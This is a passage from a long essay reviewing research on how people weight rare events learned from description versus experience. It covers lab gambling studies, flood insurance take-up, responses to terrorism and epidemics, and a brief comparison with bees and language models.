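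People who had no record to look at gave rare wins less weight than people who read a description did, which is some sign of another cause. Each group had only about 40 people, so the experiment could have missed modest effects of memory or ambiguity. Each feature of experience that the experimenters added also moved choices in the expected direction, which would be a coincidence if none of them mattered.

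Fox and Hadar therefore seem to have been mostly right about free sampling. Seeing the rare event too few times accounts for most of the gap, and the rest looks more like weaker overweighting than true underweighting. Their explanation fits repeated choice less well. Adrian Camilleri and Ben Newell compared the two methods directly in 2011 and found strong evidence of underweighting only in repeated choice. Barron and Ursino's students also kept choosing the button with the large loss after seeing that loss the right number of times. People who choose repeatedly seem to use less of the available experience than people who study a sample and then decide once.

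Most of the evidence from fully sampled decks and urns concerns winning money. The Nottingham and Rotterdam experiments, and Barron and Ursino's boxes, contained no losses. Anyone who applies their results to disasters has to assume that people would treat a rare loss the same way they treat a rare prize.

### A gap in the other direction

Some experiments have found the reverse of the usual gap. In 2016, Glöckner and colleagues reported that people overweighted rare events more after sampling them than after reading about them, and Kellen and colleagues found a similar pattern. Both studies used methods close to the original free sampling, so the reversal does not come from an unusual way of presenting the outcomes.

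Ambiguity offers one explanation. Economists have found that when people are unsure of the probabilities, they tend to treat likely and unlikely outcomes as more alike than they are, which gives unlikely outcomes extra weight. People who sample outcomes never know the true probabilities, so they might overweight a rare event more than people who read the probabilities, provided they have seen the event at all. Cubitt and colleagues found that ambiguity about the deck had little effect, but their participants could look at a record of 40 cards, which left little room for doubt.

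Samplers may also be unsure about outcomes that look certain. After seven presses that all paid 3, the eighth might still pay something else. Much of the appeal of a safe option comes from knowing that it is safe. If samplers value it less than readers do, they may take more gambles without giving the rare outcome any less weight. This could help explain why Wulff and colleagues found signs of different weighting in problems with a safe option.

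The reversed gap is evidence against the idea that experience always causes people to underweight rare events. The gap's direction depends on what people happen to have seen and how much they think they know. It usually runs toward underweighting because most small samples don't include the rare event.

### Outcomes that people remember too well

Description and experience can lead to different choices even when no outcome is rare. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, Ludvig and Spetch (2011) had students choose between coloured doors. One door always gave 20 points, and another gave either 0 or 40 with equal chances. Two more doors worked the same way but took points away. The students gambled more with losses than with gains when they read descriptions of the options, but more with gains than with losses when they learned the outcomes from experience. They had seen the two outcomes of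 each gamble almost equally often, so neither failure to see a rare event nor a biased sample can explain the reversal.

Ludvig and Spetch suggested that people might value the amounts differently after experiencing them. Later work by the same group pointed to memory. People remember the best and worst outcomes in a set better than the rest, and in this experiment the best was winning 40 points and the worst was losing 40. People who remember these outcomes will be drawn to the gamble that could win 40 points and will avoid the one that could lose 40.

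Real disasters are both rare and extreme. Their rarity should lead people to neglect them, while their extremeness should make them easier to remember. Mason and colleagues tested these two tendencies against each other in an experiment with 250 students, nine of whom they later excluded for poor performance. Each student chose many times between two doors and saw what both would have paid. Each gamble had the same average value as the certain amount offered with it. The gamble's 10% outcome was the largest win or loss in the experiment for one group and always 0 for the other. The results below come from the second half of the session, when the students had had time to learn.

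| Certain option | Gamble | Rare outcome | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 36 | 90% chance of winning 40 | Winning nothing (not extreme) | 91% |
| Lose 4 | 10% chance of losing 40 | Losing 40 (extreme) | 79% |
| Win 4 | 10% chance of winning 40 | Winning 40 (extreme) | 24% |
| Lose 36 | 90% chance of losing 40 | Losing nothing (not extreme) | 7% |

If people neglect the rare outcome, they should like the first two gambles and dislike the last two, and the students did. But the effect was weaker when the rare outcome was extreme. Students took the gamble with a rare 40-point loss 12 percentage points less often than the one in which they might win nothing. They took the gamble with a rare 40-point win 18 percentage points more often than the one in which they might avoid a loss. Mason and colleagues reproduced this pattern by assuming that people recall three outcomes and are slightly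 more likely to recall extreme ones.

Rarity had the stronger effect. Even when the rare outcome was the worst one possible, students risked it nearly four times out of five. One weakness is that each comparison sets a gain against a loss, which may account for part of the 12 or 18 points. A more serious limit is that "extreme" meant only the highest or lowest number in a set, and the worst outcome was ten times as bad as the certain loss. The experiment gives reason to expect that people will remember a terrible event better than its frequency would suggest, but it cannot show how much better they would remember one that killed somebody they knew.

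### Bumblebees and language models

Bees and some language models also choose as if they neglect rare events, though similar choices can come from different processes. Leslie Real thought his bumblebees underperceived rare events partly because limited memory shortened the sample they could use, an explanation close to the small-samples account of human choice. Horowitz and Plonsky gave their repeated-choice tasks to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models took the gamble with the rare 10-point loss in 74% to 90% of rounds, depending on the model and how it received the history, compared with 71% for people. But they reacted sharply to a loss in the next round and hardly at all in the one after, with no sign of the wave seen in people. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 language models, most of them newer, and 360 people on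 single choices, with either stated probabilities or a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. Leading models trained for reasoning, such as GPT-5.1, mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff in both formats, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 chose it much less often when they had only the list. The choices of smaller reasoning models also changed considerably between formats. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and giving a model a list it can read all at once is closer to giving it a description than to having it experience outcomes one at a time, as a person or a bee does.

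## Overweighting, overestimating and ignoring a described risk

The Technion students who kept pressing the button with the 20-point loss also overestimated how likely that loss was. They seemed too worried about it in their estimates but not worried enough in their choices. People can also fail to think about a risk at all, which is different from overestimating its probability or underweighting it in a choice.

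Suppose a householder reads that her street has a 1% chance of flooding each year, and that a flood would cost her $50,000. The expected loss is $500 a year. If she would pay up to $2,000 a year for full cover, she is giving the flood a decision weight of 4%, even if she still estimates the chance at 1% when asked. She could also overestimate the chance at 5% and buy nothing. Or she may not think of the flood at all when she goes through the household bills. Surveys are bad at detecting this, because asking about the flood makes her think of it.

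In 1998, Craig Fox and Amos Tversky linked estimates to weights with a two-stage model, in which people first judge how likely an event is and then apply prospect theory's curve to that judgment. The curve for losses turns the Technion students' average estimate of 27% into a weight of about 31%. Anyone who gave the loss a weight above 15% should have preferred to lose 3 points for certain, yet the students usually took the gamble.

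### Overestimating a loss and still risking it

Barron and Yechiam (2009), *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, had reported the same experiment, with the same figures, four years before Barron and Ursino's article, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence. But Barron and Yechiam ran two more experiments with the same result. In all three, the rare outcome had a probability of 15% and the two options had equal expected value. The percentages below come from the second half of each session, when students estimated the probability of the rare outcome on the next round.

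| Certain option | Gamble | Rare outcome | Average estimate | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 | Lose 20 or nothing | Losing 20 | 27% | 80% |
| Lose 1.3 | Lose 3 or lose 1 (for half the students, 4 points added to every outcome) | The worse outcome | 22% | 81% |
| Win 2.7 | Win 18 or nothing | Winning 18 | 21% | 23% |

Half of the 40 students in the second experiment both overestimated the rare event and underweighted it, as did all 20 in the third. The averages therefore don't hide two separate groups, one that overestimates and one that underweights. Fear can't be the whole explanation, since the students in the third experiment overestimated the chance of a prize and then passed it up.

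Barron and Yechiam think people use memory differently when estimating a probability and when making a choice. A rare event stands out, so it comes to mind easily when someone asks how likely it is. A choice relies on a few remembered rounds, and most of those are uneventful. Random error also pushes estimates upwards. If the true figure is 15%, a person whose impression is roughly right but whose answers vary can guess at most 15 points too low, but up to 85 points too high.

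A fresh loss made the students more cautious, even though they thought another loss had become less likely. In the first experiment, they took the gamble 56% of the time just after losing 20, compared with 77% after a safe round. Yet they put the chance of a loss at 18% just after one and at 28% otherwise.

Barron and Yechiam looked for the same pattern in Israel in the summer of 2002, after a 700-day period in which suicide bombers had attacked on 71 days. They asked 43 students how cautious they were on the day after an attack, and a separate group of 42 how likely another attack was. On five-point scales, caution averaged 3.56 after a fatal attack and 2.58 after a quiet day, while the judged chance of an attack averaged 2.21 after a fatal attack and 3.52 after a quiet day. Attacks were almost twice as likely on the day after an attack, although the evidence for that difference is weak.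 The students' reported behaviour therefore matched the actual pattern of attacks better than their beliefs did. However, the survey relied on students' memories of how cautious they had been, and nobody answered both sets of questions.

### Are the two really in conflict?

In *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with 412 Australian participants and got the same averages, but they doubt that people were contradicting themselves. Most participants seemed to think the losses followed a pattern they could predict. Someone who believes this will give a different probability each round and gamble when the next loss seems far off.

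Suppose a person wrongly believes that losses follow a pattern. They put the chance of losing 20 points at 10% in four rounds out of five, and at 90% in the fifth, when a loss seems due. Their average estimate is 26%. The gamble is worth taking whenever the estimate is below 15%, so they gamble in 80% of rounds without ever acting against their own beliefs. Barron and Yechiam found almost exactly this average estimate and this rate of gambling.

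Several results support this reading. Estimates rose and fell with the number of rounds since the last loss for 77% of participants in the two larger experiments, and 83% gambled less often when their estimate was higher. At the end, participants recalled seeing about 15 large losses on average, when the true number was 18, so they had not formed an exaggerated memory of how often large losses happened. Paying them for accurate estimates brought those estimates closer to 15%, and in the largest experiment it also made them gamble more, as expected if choices follow beliefs.

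I don't think the puzzle is solved, because people can gamble less when they estimate a higher risk and still gamble too much at every estimate. The rare outcome was also always the bad one, so this doesn't explain why the students who overestimated the chance of a prize then passed it up.

### Surveys of rare dangers

Overestimates of rare risks are also common when people have not sampled any outcomes. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people how many Americans die each year from various causes, and found that they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) describes one of these studies, in which people first learned that car accidents killed 50,000 a year and then judged 40 other causes. They thought accidents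 killed about as many people as diseases, which actually killed about 15 times as many. Relative to the general trend, their estimates were too high for dramatic causes such as homicide and too low for quiet ones such as diabetes.

Barron and Yechiam cite a survey in which teenagers put their chance of dying in the near future at 18.6%, when the real figure was about 0.04%. Such an estimate does not reliably show how much weight teenagers give the risk of death when they make decisions. The same caution applies to survey estimates of the risk of human extinction.

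### What naming an outcome does

A description can give a rare event more influence without changing anyone's estimate of it. Erev, Glozman and Hertwig (2008), in *What impacts the impact of rare events*, call this the mere-presentation effect. They let 109 Technion students sample freely from pairs of buttons. About half the students saw blank buttons, and the rest saw buttons labelled with their possible outcomes, such as "4 or 0", but no probabilities. When the choice was between an 80% chance of winning 4 and a certain 3, 72% of the students with blank buttons took the gamble, compared with 40% of those with labelled ones.

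Some students had never drawn the zero and learned from the labels that it was possible, but this can't explain much of the 32-point difference. The students with blank buttons typically drew from the gamble about ten times, and only about one person in nine would miss a 20% outcome in ten draws.

A further experiment removed the problem by using a game whose outcomes anyone could work out. A casino flips a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at 2 shekels and doubles with each extra flip. Students who read only the rule would pay a median of 4.5 shekels to play. Others saw a list of 20 prizes running up to about a million shekels and would pay 10, even though the list capped the top prize and so cut the game's expected value from infinity to 21 shekels. Another 35 students wrote down the probability of every prize before bidding. Only four overestimated any probability, and the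 median bid was still 10. Listing the large prizes had increased their weight, while the probability estimates stayed accurate or slightly low. The students weren't playing for real money, and 10 shekels is still well below 21, so this is evidence that they gave the large prizes more weight, but not that they gave them too much.

Listing the possible outcomes may matter less to people who already have plenty of feedback. De Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues (2014), in *Beware of black swans*, note that it reduces the underweighting of rare outcomes when people sample the options freely, but perhaps not when they choose repeatedly and see the payoffs of both options.

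### Listing the ways something could happen

Splitting a danger into its parts raises its judged probability as well. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory, which says that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

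P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for B. The theory's main claim is that the parts of an event, listed separately, usually have more total support than the event has under a single name. Suppose "a disaster destroys this house within ten years" has a support of 5 and "no disaster does" has 95. The judged probability is 5/(5 + 95), or 5%. If "a disaster" is replaced with "a fire, a flood, a storm or a landslide", and each of the four has a support of 3, the total is 12 and the judged probability rises to 12/(12 + 95), or about 11%, although nothing about the house has changed.

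Fox and Tversky found this kind of effect in bets on the 1995 American basketball championship, when eight teams were left. Each bet paid $160 if it won. The median person valued a bet on Chicago at $49 and a bet on Indiana at $29. A bet on the Central division, which won if either team did, should have been worth about $78, but people valued it at $49, the same as Chicago alone. These prices reflect both people's probability estimates and the weights they gave those estimates, so prospect theory's curve could account for some of the shortfall.

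People seldom notice what a list leaves out. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment in which people saw either a full diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start or a version with half the causes removed. Both groups judged their diagram about equally complete. Mechanics with about 15 years' experience did little better.

A longer list does not always give the rare event more weight, either. De Palma and colleagues report a study by Fox and others that described a bet paying $150 if a 12-sided die landed on 1 or 2. When the description was that compact, people chose much as prospect theory predicts. When a table gave each face its own line, ten of the twelve lines read $0, and people's preferences reversed and resembled those of people who had learned from experience. A description is therefore most likely to inflate a small risk when it lists the dangers but not the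 ways that nothing happens.

### Is overweighting just confusion?

The size of a decision weight depends partly on how researchers measure it. Erev and colleagues asked people to compare a 10% chance of losing 32 points with various certain losses. When the certain losses ranged from 0 to 32 points, the median person treated the gamble as equal to a certain loss of 6 points. When they ranged only from 0 to 4, the median was 2.6. The gamble's expected loss is 3.2 points, so people seemed to overweight the risk with the wider range and underweight it with the narrower one. People who are unsure what a gamble is worth apparently give answers closer to the middle of the range they are shown.

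Some economists now think that much of prospect theory's pattern arises this way. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) asked people how sure they were of their own valuations. Those who were less sure responded less to differences in probability, so they treated small chances as larger than they were and large chances as smaller. Ryan Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity*, removed the risk. If ten of 100 boxes hold $20 and the rest are empty, a lottery pays the contents of one box picked at random, while Oprea's "mirror" pays the average of all the boxes, which is $2 for certain. People misvalued mirrors in much the same way as lotteries, even though a mirror has no rare event to fear or hope for.

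Banki and colleagues dispute this in a published comment. Many of Oprea's participants had made mistakes on the questions that checked whether they understood the task, and those who made none valued the mirrors much closer to their true worth. If people mistook the mirrors for lotteries, the similar prices they gave for the two prove little. One can reply that complexity produces misunderstanding, but that makes the theory harder to test. Enke and Graeber's evidence doesn't depend on the mirrors, so confusion probably explains some overweighting, though how much is unsettled.

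### Paying nothing or paying far too much

All these accounts predict that people will give too much weight to a small risk that is described to them. Kahneman and Tversky had already recognized in 1979 that people may also ignore such a risk, because people have trouble comprehending extreme probabilities.

Two years earlier, Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, had found that people neglected unlikely large losses. People considered several urns, each holding 1,000 balls. In one, drawing the single blue ball meant losing 1,000 points. In another, drawing any of 250 blue balls meant losing 4. Insurance cost 1 point for any urn, exactly the expected loss. If prospect theory's curve held at such low probabilities and every point counted equally, insurance against the 1,000-point loss would be worth about 8 points and insurance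 against the 4-point loss only 1.2. But people bought more insurance against the likely small losses. The researchers suggested that people may not protect themselves against a loss whose probability falls below some threshold.

Later attempts to repeat this gave different results. In *To Insure or not to Insure?*, Theil (2000) gave 118 students in Vienna similar choices, with losses in money and probabilities stated as losses per thousand. At a fair price, 59.8% insured against the 1-in-1,000 loss and 28.2% against the 1-in-4 loss. This is the reverse of the 1977 result, which Theil calls an artefact of the urns and points. He may be right about the ranking, but even in his study, about 40% turned down fairly priced cover against the largest loss, which people who overweighted its probability should have been keen to buy.

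The average response to a rare risk may describe almost nobody. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the insurance was worth. The same split appeared when the loss was $40, and it lasted through 50 rounds. People can learn little about a 1% risk from 50 rounds, since there is a 61% chance that the loss never occurs.

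Suppose half of a group pays nothing to avoid a 1% chance of a loss and the other half pays eight times the fair price. The average is four times the fair price, which matches the 4% weight that prospect theory's formula gives to a stated 1%. A researcher who reported only the average would conclude that people moderately overweight the risk, and would miss that half the group ignores it while the other half overweights it severely.

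### What separates the two groups

Worry seems to affect what people will pay for insurance more than probability does. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, ran an insurance experiment with large sums and very small probabilities. Again, many people would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was ambiguous, fewer people would pay nothing and the rest would pay more. In that condition, worry explained what people would pay much better than their own probability judgments did. An earlier paper, *Low-probability insurance decisions* (Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas, 2002), likewise found that concern, but not probability judgments, distinguished people who ignored the risk from those who overpaid. The papers share two authors and may share data.

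Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther also found, in *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, that worry largely explained how much people wanted action on a risk, but that worry depended heavily on how likely they thought the harm was. These are correlations, and people may report more worry about a risk because they have already decided it deserves money.

In *Neglecting Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) suggest an explanation for neglect that doesn't involve emotion. Finding out the probability of a rare event takes effort, and a person who expects it to be tiny may reasonably not bother. This fits a homeowner who has never looked at a flood map. It fits less well when an experimenter has just stated the probability, although a person might still not bother to work out how a 1 in 1,000 risk should affect a price.

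### Below one percent

In the most telling result for catastrophes, Schade and colleagues raised an ambiguous probability a thousandfold and what people would pay hardly changed. If payment barely depends on probability, the degree of overweighting depends mainly on how small the probability is. Someone who will pay $20 to insure against losing $10,000 is paying twice the expected loss if the chance is 1 in 1,000, but 2,000 times the expected loss if it is 1 in a million. That person is no more fearful in the second case and may not have used the probability at all. Someone who pays nothing in either case is equally insensitive to probability.

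The laboratory curves don't provide a decision weight for a one-in-a-million event. McClelland and colleagues tested no probability below 1%, and the rarest loss in the urn games, in a longer version of the 1977 experiment, had a probability of 1 in 10,000. The experiments with smaller probabilities suggest that people split into groups, but not how large each group would be for a different danger. In all of these experiments, an experimenter brought up the risk, described the loss and offered a way to pay to avoid it. People who ignore a risk in ordinary life have usually had none of those prompts, so the share who bid nothing in a laboratory probably understates how many would give the same risk no thought at home.

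## How people respond to disasters they have lived through

If the recency rule holds for real disasters, people should take more precautions just after one and fewer as years pass without another. Records of insurance, hotel stays and driving show much of this pattern. But the people in those records also faced changing prices, government rules and news coverage, which laboratory experiments exclude.

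### Flood insurance after a flood

American homeowners decide each year whether to buy flood insurance, so the number of policies gives a running record of how seriously they take the risk. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, followed communities across the United States from 1990 to 2007, a period with 643 floods serious enough for a presidential disaster declaration. In simplified form, his equation is:

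ln(policies per person) = Σ βτWτ + community effect + state-and-year effect + error

Wτ is 1 if the community flooded τ years ago and 0 if it didn't, so βτ is the effect of a flood τ years later. The community effect accounts for anything permanent about a town, such as how much of it lies in the flood plain. The state-and-year effect accounts for anything that happened across the whole state that year, such as a recession. The remaining variation comes largely from which towns happened to flood in which years.

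In *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023) found that flood insurance take-up showed no trend before a flood. It rose by 8% in the year of the flood, peaked at 9% above its old level the year after, and after nine years was no longer distinguishable from that level. Take-up rose and fell in the same way when a second flood hit the same community. These increases are proportional, so a town with 100 policies gained about nine at the peak. Most uninsured people remained uninsured, and Choi and colleagues cite estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties have no flood insurance.

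Price can't explain the rise and fall in insurance. The federal government set premiums by flood zone for the whole country and did not raise them for homes that had flooded, and in real terms they barely changed over the period. Later declines are poor evidence that people have stopped worrying about floods, because the government restructured its rates. According to EconoFact, that reform increased the number of policies households gave up each year from 31,000 to 84,000. Frank (2025), in *Homeowners drop flood insurance as FEMA rates rise*, puts the total number of households that have dropped their insurance at nearly a quarter of a million.

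A more serious rival explanation is that homeowners in high-risk areas who accept federal disaster aid are required to buy flood insurance. Kousky (2017), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?*, examined policies in the Atlantic and Gulf coast states and found that take-up rose by a little over 7% after a hurricane, but that the effect was gone three years later. Purchases that the aid rules did not require rose by only 1.5%, according to her Resources article *Buying Flood Insurance after the Hurricane*, so on her figures the requirement accounts for most of the increase.

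The rule can't explain why people who hadn't been flooded bought insurance. Gallagher found that take-up rose by about 3% in unflooded communities that shared a local television market with a flooded one. Stations in markets with a flood ran more than three times as many stories about large floods. Within a television market, people far from the flood responded as much as those near it, and people responded no more strongly when the flooded county had a flood history like their own. Acquaintances seem to matter too. According to a paper summarized in Insurance Journal's *Study* (2024), take-up rose across the country after hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017, and a county's Facebook friendships with people in the flooded areas drove the increase. Television reports and friends' accounts are descriptions, so part of the rise in demand after a flood is not a response to experience.

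Choi and her co-authors looked only at places where insurance is voluntary. A flood disaster raised take-up there by 7% the following year, far above Kousky's 1.5%, and the effect was gone after five years, or sooner in inland states. The two studies cover different floods and places, so the size of the voluntary response remains uncertain, but in both it was temporary. Choi's team also found that owners responded more when the disaster reached their main home than when it reached a second one, which is some evidence that living through a flood has an effect beyond that of hearing about it.

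Gallagher also asked whether people who learn correctly from the record would behave this way. Suppose homeowners estimate the yearly chance of a flood as:

(floods on record + α) / (years on record + α + β)

Here α and β stand for what people believed before looking at the record. Setting α = 1 and β = 9 is like starting with a record of one flood in ten years. Someone who knows of 5 floods in the past 50 years puts the chance at 6/60, or 10%, and another flood the next year raises that to 7/61, or 11.5%. A newcomer who has seen five dry years starts at 1/15, or 6.7%, and the same flood nearly doubles the estimate, to 2/16, or 12.5%. When Gallagher simulated homeowners who gave equal weight to every year since 1958, their estimates generally rose too little after a flood and fell back too slowly. The simulation fit better when homeowners gave older floods less weight, as in the recency rule,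 or counted only the years since they had moved in.

Forgetting and moving house would therefore produce much the same curve. Gallagher's data did not show who had dropped a policy, and his indirect tests gave conflicting results. Take-up fell quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed fairly level in shrinking ones, as we would expect if newcomers ignore floods from before they arrived. But counties with many people moving in did not differ clearly from the rest.

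The records show that a recent flood changes homeowners' behaviour far more than it should change their estimate of future flood risk. This pattern does not establish that they underweight floods in quiet years. The government set most premiums 30–40% above the damage it expected to pay for, so a person with accurate beliefs and little dislike of risk could reasonably decline to buy insurance.

### Villages founded near the river

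Nine years is short compared with the interval between the worst floods. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied much longer periods using the founding dates of 1,293 Czech towns and villages. For each of seven extreme floods of the Vltava from 1118 to 1845, they measured how high above the nearest stream or river people founded new settlements in the 25 years before the flood and the 50 years after it.

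In the first 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements higher up. In the next 25, the second generation founded them about as close to the water as before the flood, and this did not change in the third and fourth generations. The data cover only new settlements, though retellings sometimes describe villagers moving back to the river. Most of the second generation's founders would have been too young to remember the flood, or not yet born. Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses.

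The study's comparison group raises doubts about this. The researchers meant to use the rest of the Czech lands as a control for the Vltava basin, but the move to higher ground was larger there than in the basin. They reply that many of the floods struck much of Central Europe. That may well be true, but it leaves the study without an unflooded region, so anything else that changed where people settled from one generation to the next could have produced the same curve. A separate analysis of 252 settlements in valleys with mapped flood zones found that, overall, the share founded inside those zones was no different before and after floods, although the two shares diverged in later centuries as more people built in the zones in the years before a flood.

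People also had good reasons to live near water. They needed it every day, while an extreme flood came once in several generations. Safe land ran short as the population grew, and landownership and local politics restricted where anyone could build. Even founders who remembered the flood perfectly might have settled on the riverbank. The study records only where people settled, so it can't separate these reasons from forgetting.

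Flood marks, as well as witnesses, may keep a flood in public memory. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* identifies 16 floods in those two years, of which only the Magdalena Flood survived in public memory. Local authorities in German towns had put up flood marks and plaques on well-known buildings after it, perhaps for the first time on that scale. That might explain why people remembered it, although chroniclers also gave it more prominence than the floods that followed.

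### Tourists and residents under attack

Most floods are followed by years without another, but during the Second Intifada, attackers killed people in Israel in every month from September 2000 to October 2003, often in cafés, restaurants and hotels. Yechiam, Barron and Erev (2005), in *The role of personal experience in contributing to different patterns of response*, compared how foreign visitors and Israelis reacted. In October 2000, hotel nights fell by almost 60% among foreign visitors and by about 10% among Israelis. A year later, foreign stays were down 80% and Israeli stays were up 20%. Revenues at Israeli coffee shops rose in 2002 and 2003, although the attacks continued.

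The proposed explanation is that residents go out repeatedly without being harmed, while foreigners who cancel trips know the danger only from the news. In a telephone survey of 152 people in Haifa, 40% recalled planning to go to restaurants less often after the attacks. Of those, 42% later changed their minds, typically after about a month, and only one person changed in the opposite direction.

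Residents and tourists differ in other ways, as Yechiam and colleagues acknowledge. A tourist can easily visit another country instead, but an Israeli can avoid the risk in cafés only by giving them up. Some Israelis also went out to show solidarity. The owner of a Haifa restaurant where an attack had killed 16 people said that many customers came to support him when he reopened. Hotels had also cut their prices, but the discounts did not bring foreigners back. Israeli stays kept rising after January 2001, when the deals were best. The September 11 attacks also complicate the comparison a year later, because many people were avoiding flying anywhere in October 2001.

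To isolate the effect of experience, the researchers gave 78 Technion students a choice between two gambles. The safer one usually cost 2 agorot (less than half a US cent) but cost 8 on 0.5% of rounds. The riskier one usually cost 1 agora but cost 200 on 0.5% of rounds. Their average costs were almost the same, at 2.03 agorot for the safer gamble and 1.995 for the riskier one. All the students could read these odds. When students had to divide 100 rounds between the gambles in advance, they gave 42% to the riskier one. Students who chose round by round and saw each result chose it 69% of the time. They started below 50% and chose it more often as the session went on. However, the figures for the two halves of the session, 58% and 67%, don't average to the reported 69%.

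Random assignment rules out culture, prices and the difficulty of staying away as explanations for the difference in the experiment, but it can't show how much of the difference between tourists and Israelis had the same cause. Only four of the 24 students who chose round by round suffered the large loss, whereas everyone in Haifa knew that the attacks were happening. All four went on to choose the riskier gamble more often than not, which fits the recovery in the cafés, but that is a very small sample.

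### When caution stays

Foreign tourists who stay away from Haifa see the news but don't experience the city's safe days, so their fear persists. This also happens in the hot-stove effect, which Jerker Denrell and James March named in 2001 after a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and then avoids even cold ones.

Suppose that each visit to a restaurant carries a 5% chance of food poisoning, and that customers never return after falling ill. About 23% of customers will fall ill within their first five visits. In their experience, at least 20% of visits lead to food poisoning, which is at least four times the true rate. A customer poisoned on the third visit would need 17 more safe meals to bring that rate down to 5%, but won't return to eat them. Customers who have not yet fallen ill underestimate the risk, but because they keep going back, further visits could correct their estimate.

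The effect occurs only when people can avoid the risk and learn nothing while avoiding it. A homeowner after a flood meets neither condition. She experiences the dry years whether or not she has bought insurance, and each one makes the policy look less necessary. Yechiam and colleagues compare the Israeli recovery to the treatment of phobias, in which therapists break the cycle of avoidance by exposing patients to what they fear under safe conditions.

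Driving is also hard for most American teenagers to give up. For *Do Young Drivers Become Safer After Being Involved in a Collision?* (2017), O'Brien, Bible and colleagues put cameras and accelerometers in the cars of 254 drivers aged 16 and 17, and counted how many times per 1,000 miles each car accelerated, braked or turned too sharply. Forty-one of the drivers had a severe crash, one that caused injury, major damage or something comparable. According to HealthDay's *Serious Crash Often a Wake Up Call for Teen Drivers*, their rate of risky manoeuvres then fell by 34%. It began to rise again after about two months, but stayed below the level before the crash.

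The researchers counted manoeuvres per mile, so less driving alone doesn't explain the drop. It could still come from having a parent in the passenger seat or driving a different car. Crashes also tend to happen when people are driving unusually badly, so some improvement would have followed anyway. The teenagers who never crashed gradually became safer too, so it is hard to say how much of the lasting difference came from the crash. O'Brien said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Teens Drive More Safely in the Months After a Crash* that the result needed repeating with more drivers.

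The best-known case of lasting caution is financial. In 2011, Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used American household surveys from 1960 to 2007 to compare people by the stock-market returns they had experienced. People who had experienced worse returns, such as those who lived through the Great Depression, took fewer financial risks, even decades later. Recent returns had more influence than distant ones, so this caution also fades, but over a working life rather than a few years.

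The design controls for prices and news coverage better than the flood or tourism studies do, because people of different ages who answer a survey in the same year face the same share prices and read the same headlines. It is less able to rule out other differences between generations, such as what their parents taught them about debt. Hot-stove learning is at most part of the explanation, because someone who sold all their shares in 1932 could still read in the newspaper how those shares were doing, much as a participant in an experiment can see what the other button would have paid.

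The flood records don't show that worse disasters leave longer-lasting caution, although Hertwig and Wulff suggest that the size of the harm matters. Gallagher split floods at the median cost per resident and found the same rise and decline in insurance after expensive floods as after cheaper ones. These are averages over whole communities, however, and a family that lost its house may well stay insured for longer than its neighbours.

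### South Korea's missiles and its epidemics

In May 2017, the American columnist Thomas Friedman woke in Seoul to the news that North Korea had fired a missile into the sea. He expected sirens, but there were none, and the hotel's breakfast room was full. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, along with six nuclear tests. Yet when COVID-19 appeared, South Korea reacted quickly and forcefully, before most other countries had acted. National temperament can't explain both its calm about the missiles and its response to the virus.

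Hertwig and Wulff attribute South Koreans' calm about missiles and alertness to a new virus to experience. None of the missile tests over a long period had harmed South Koreans, whereas the recent MERS outbreak, in 2015, had been frightening. The government had kept information secret, hospitals had controlled infection badly, and the public had panicked.

The account is plausible, but it compares different things. A harmless test is evidence that tests are harmless, but it is weak evidence about the chance of a war, which is what an outsider in Seoul worries about. Residents can also do little about a missile except move away, whereas they can wear a mask or stay at home during an epidemic, so the difference could come from what people were able to do. The account also compares the public's calm at breakfast with a response to COVID-19 that came in large part from the government. Officials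 had failed publicly in 2015 and had strong reasons not to fail again, and the laws and testing laboratories a state sets up after such a failure can remain in place after ordinary people have stopped being afraid.

Trust in the state may have affected the public's response in either direction. People who remembered official secrecy might have ignored new instructions, or taken their own precautions because they did not expect the state to protect them. Two reactions in one country are too little evidence to distinguish these possibilities.

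South Korea's vigilance also doesn't show that the lesson of MERS would have lasted for twenty years. COVID-19 arrived within five years of MERS, and in Gallagher's data flood insurance take-up is still above its pre-flood level that long after a flood. It is also too easy to find a lesson in past experience that fits whatever happened. If the country had reacted slowly in 2020, someone could have argued that MERS had taught people that such outbreaks soon end. Hertwig and Wulff suggest looking to past experience to make sense of puzzling reactions, and it is better suited to that than to predicting them.

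Living through a disaster also affects how people respond to a new danger only if they see the two as similar. Olschewski and colleagues cite research by Ogunbode and others which found that going through a flood affected people's responses to climate change only if they blamed climate change for the flood. MERS and COVID-19 are both respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses, so people could easily connect them. A country that has been through COVID-19 might not react as strongly to a disease spread by food or mosquitoes.

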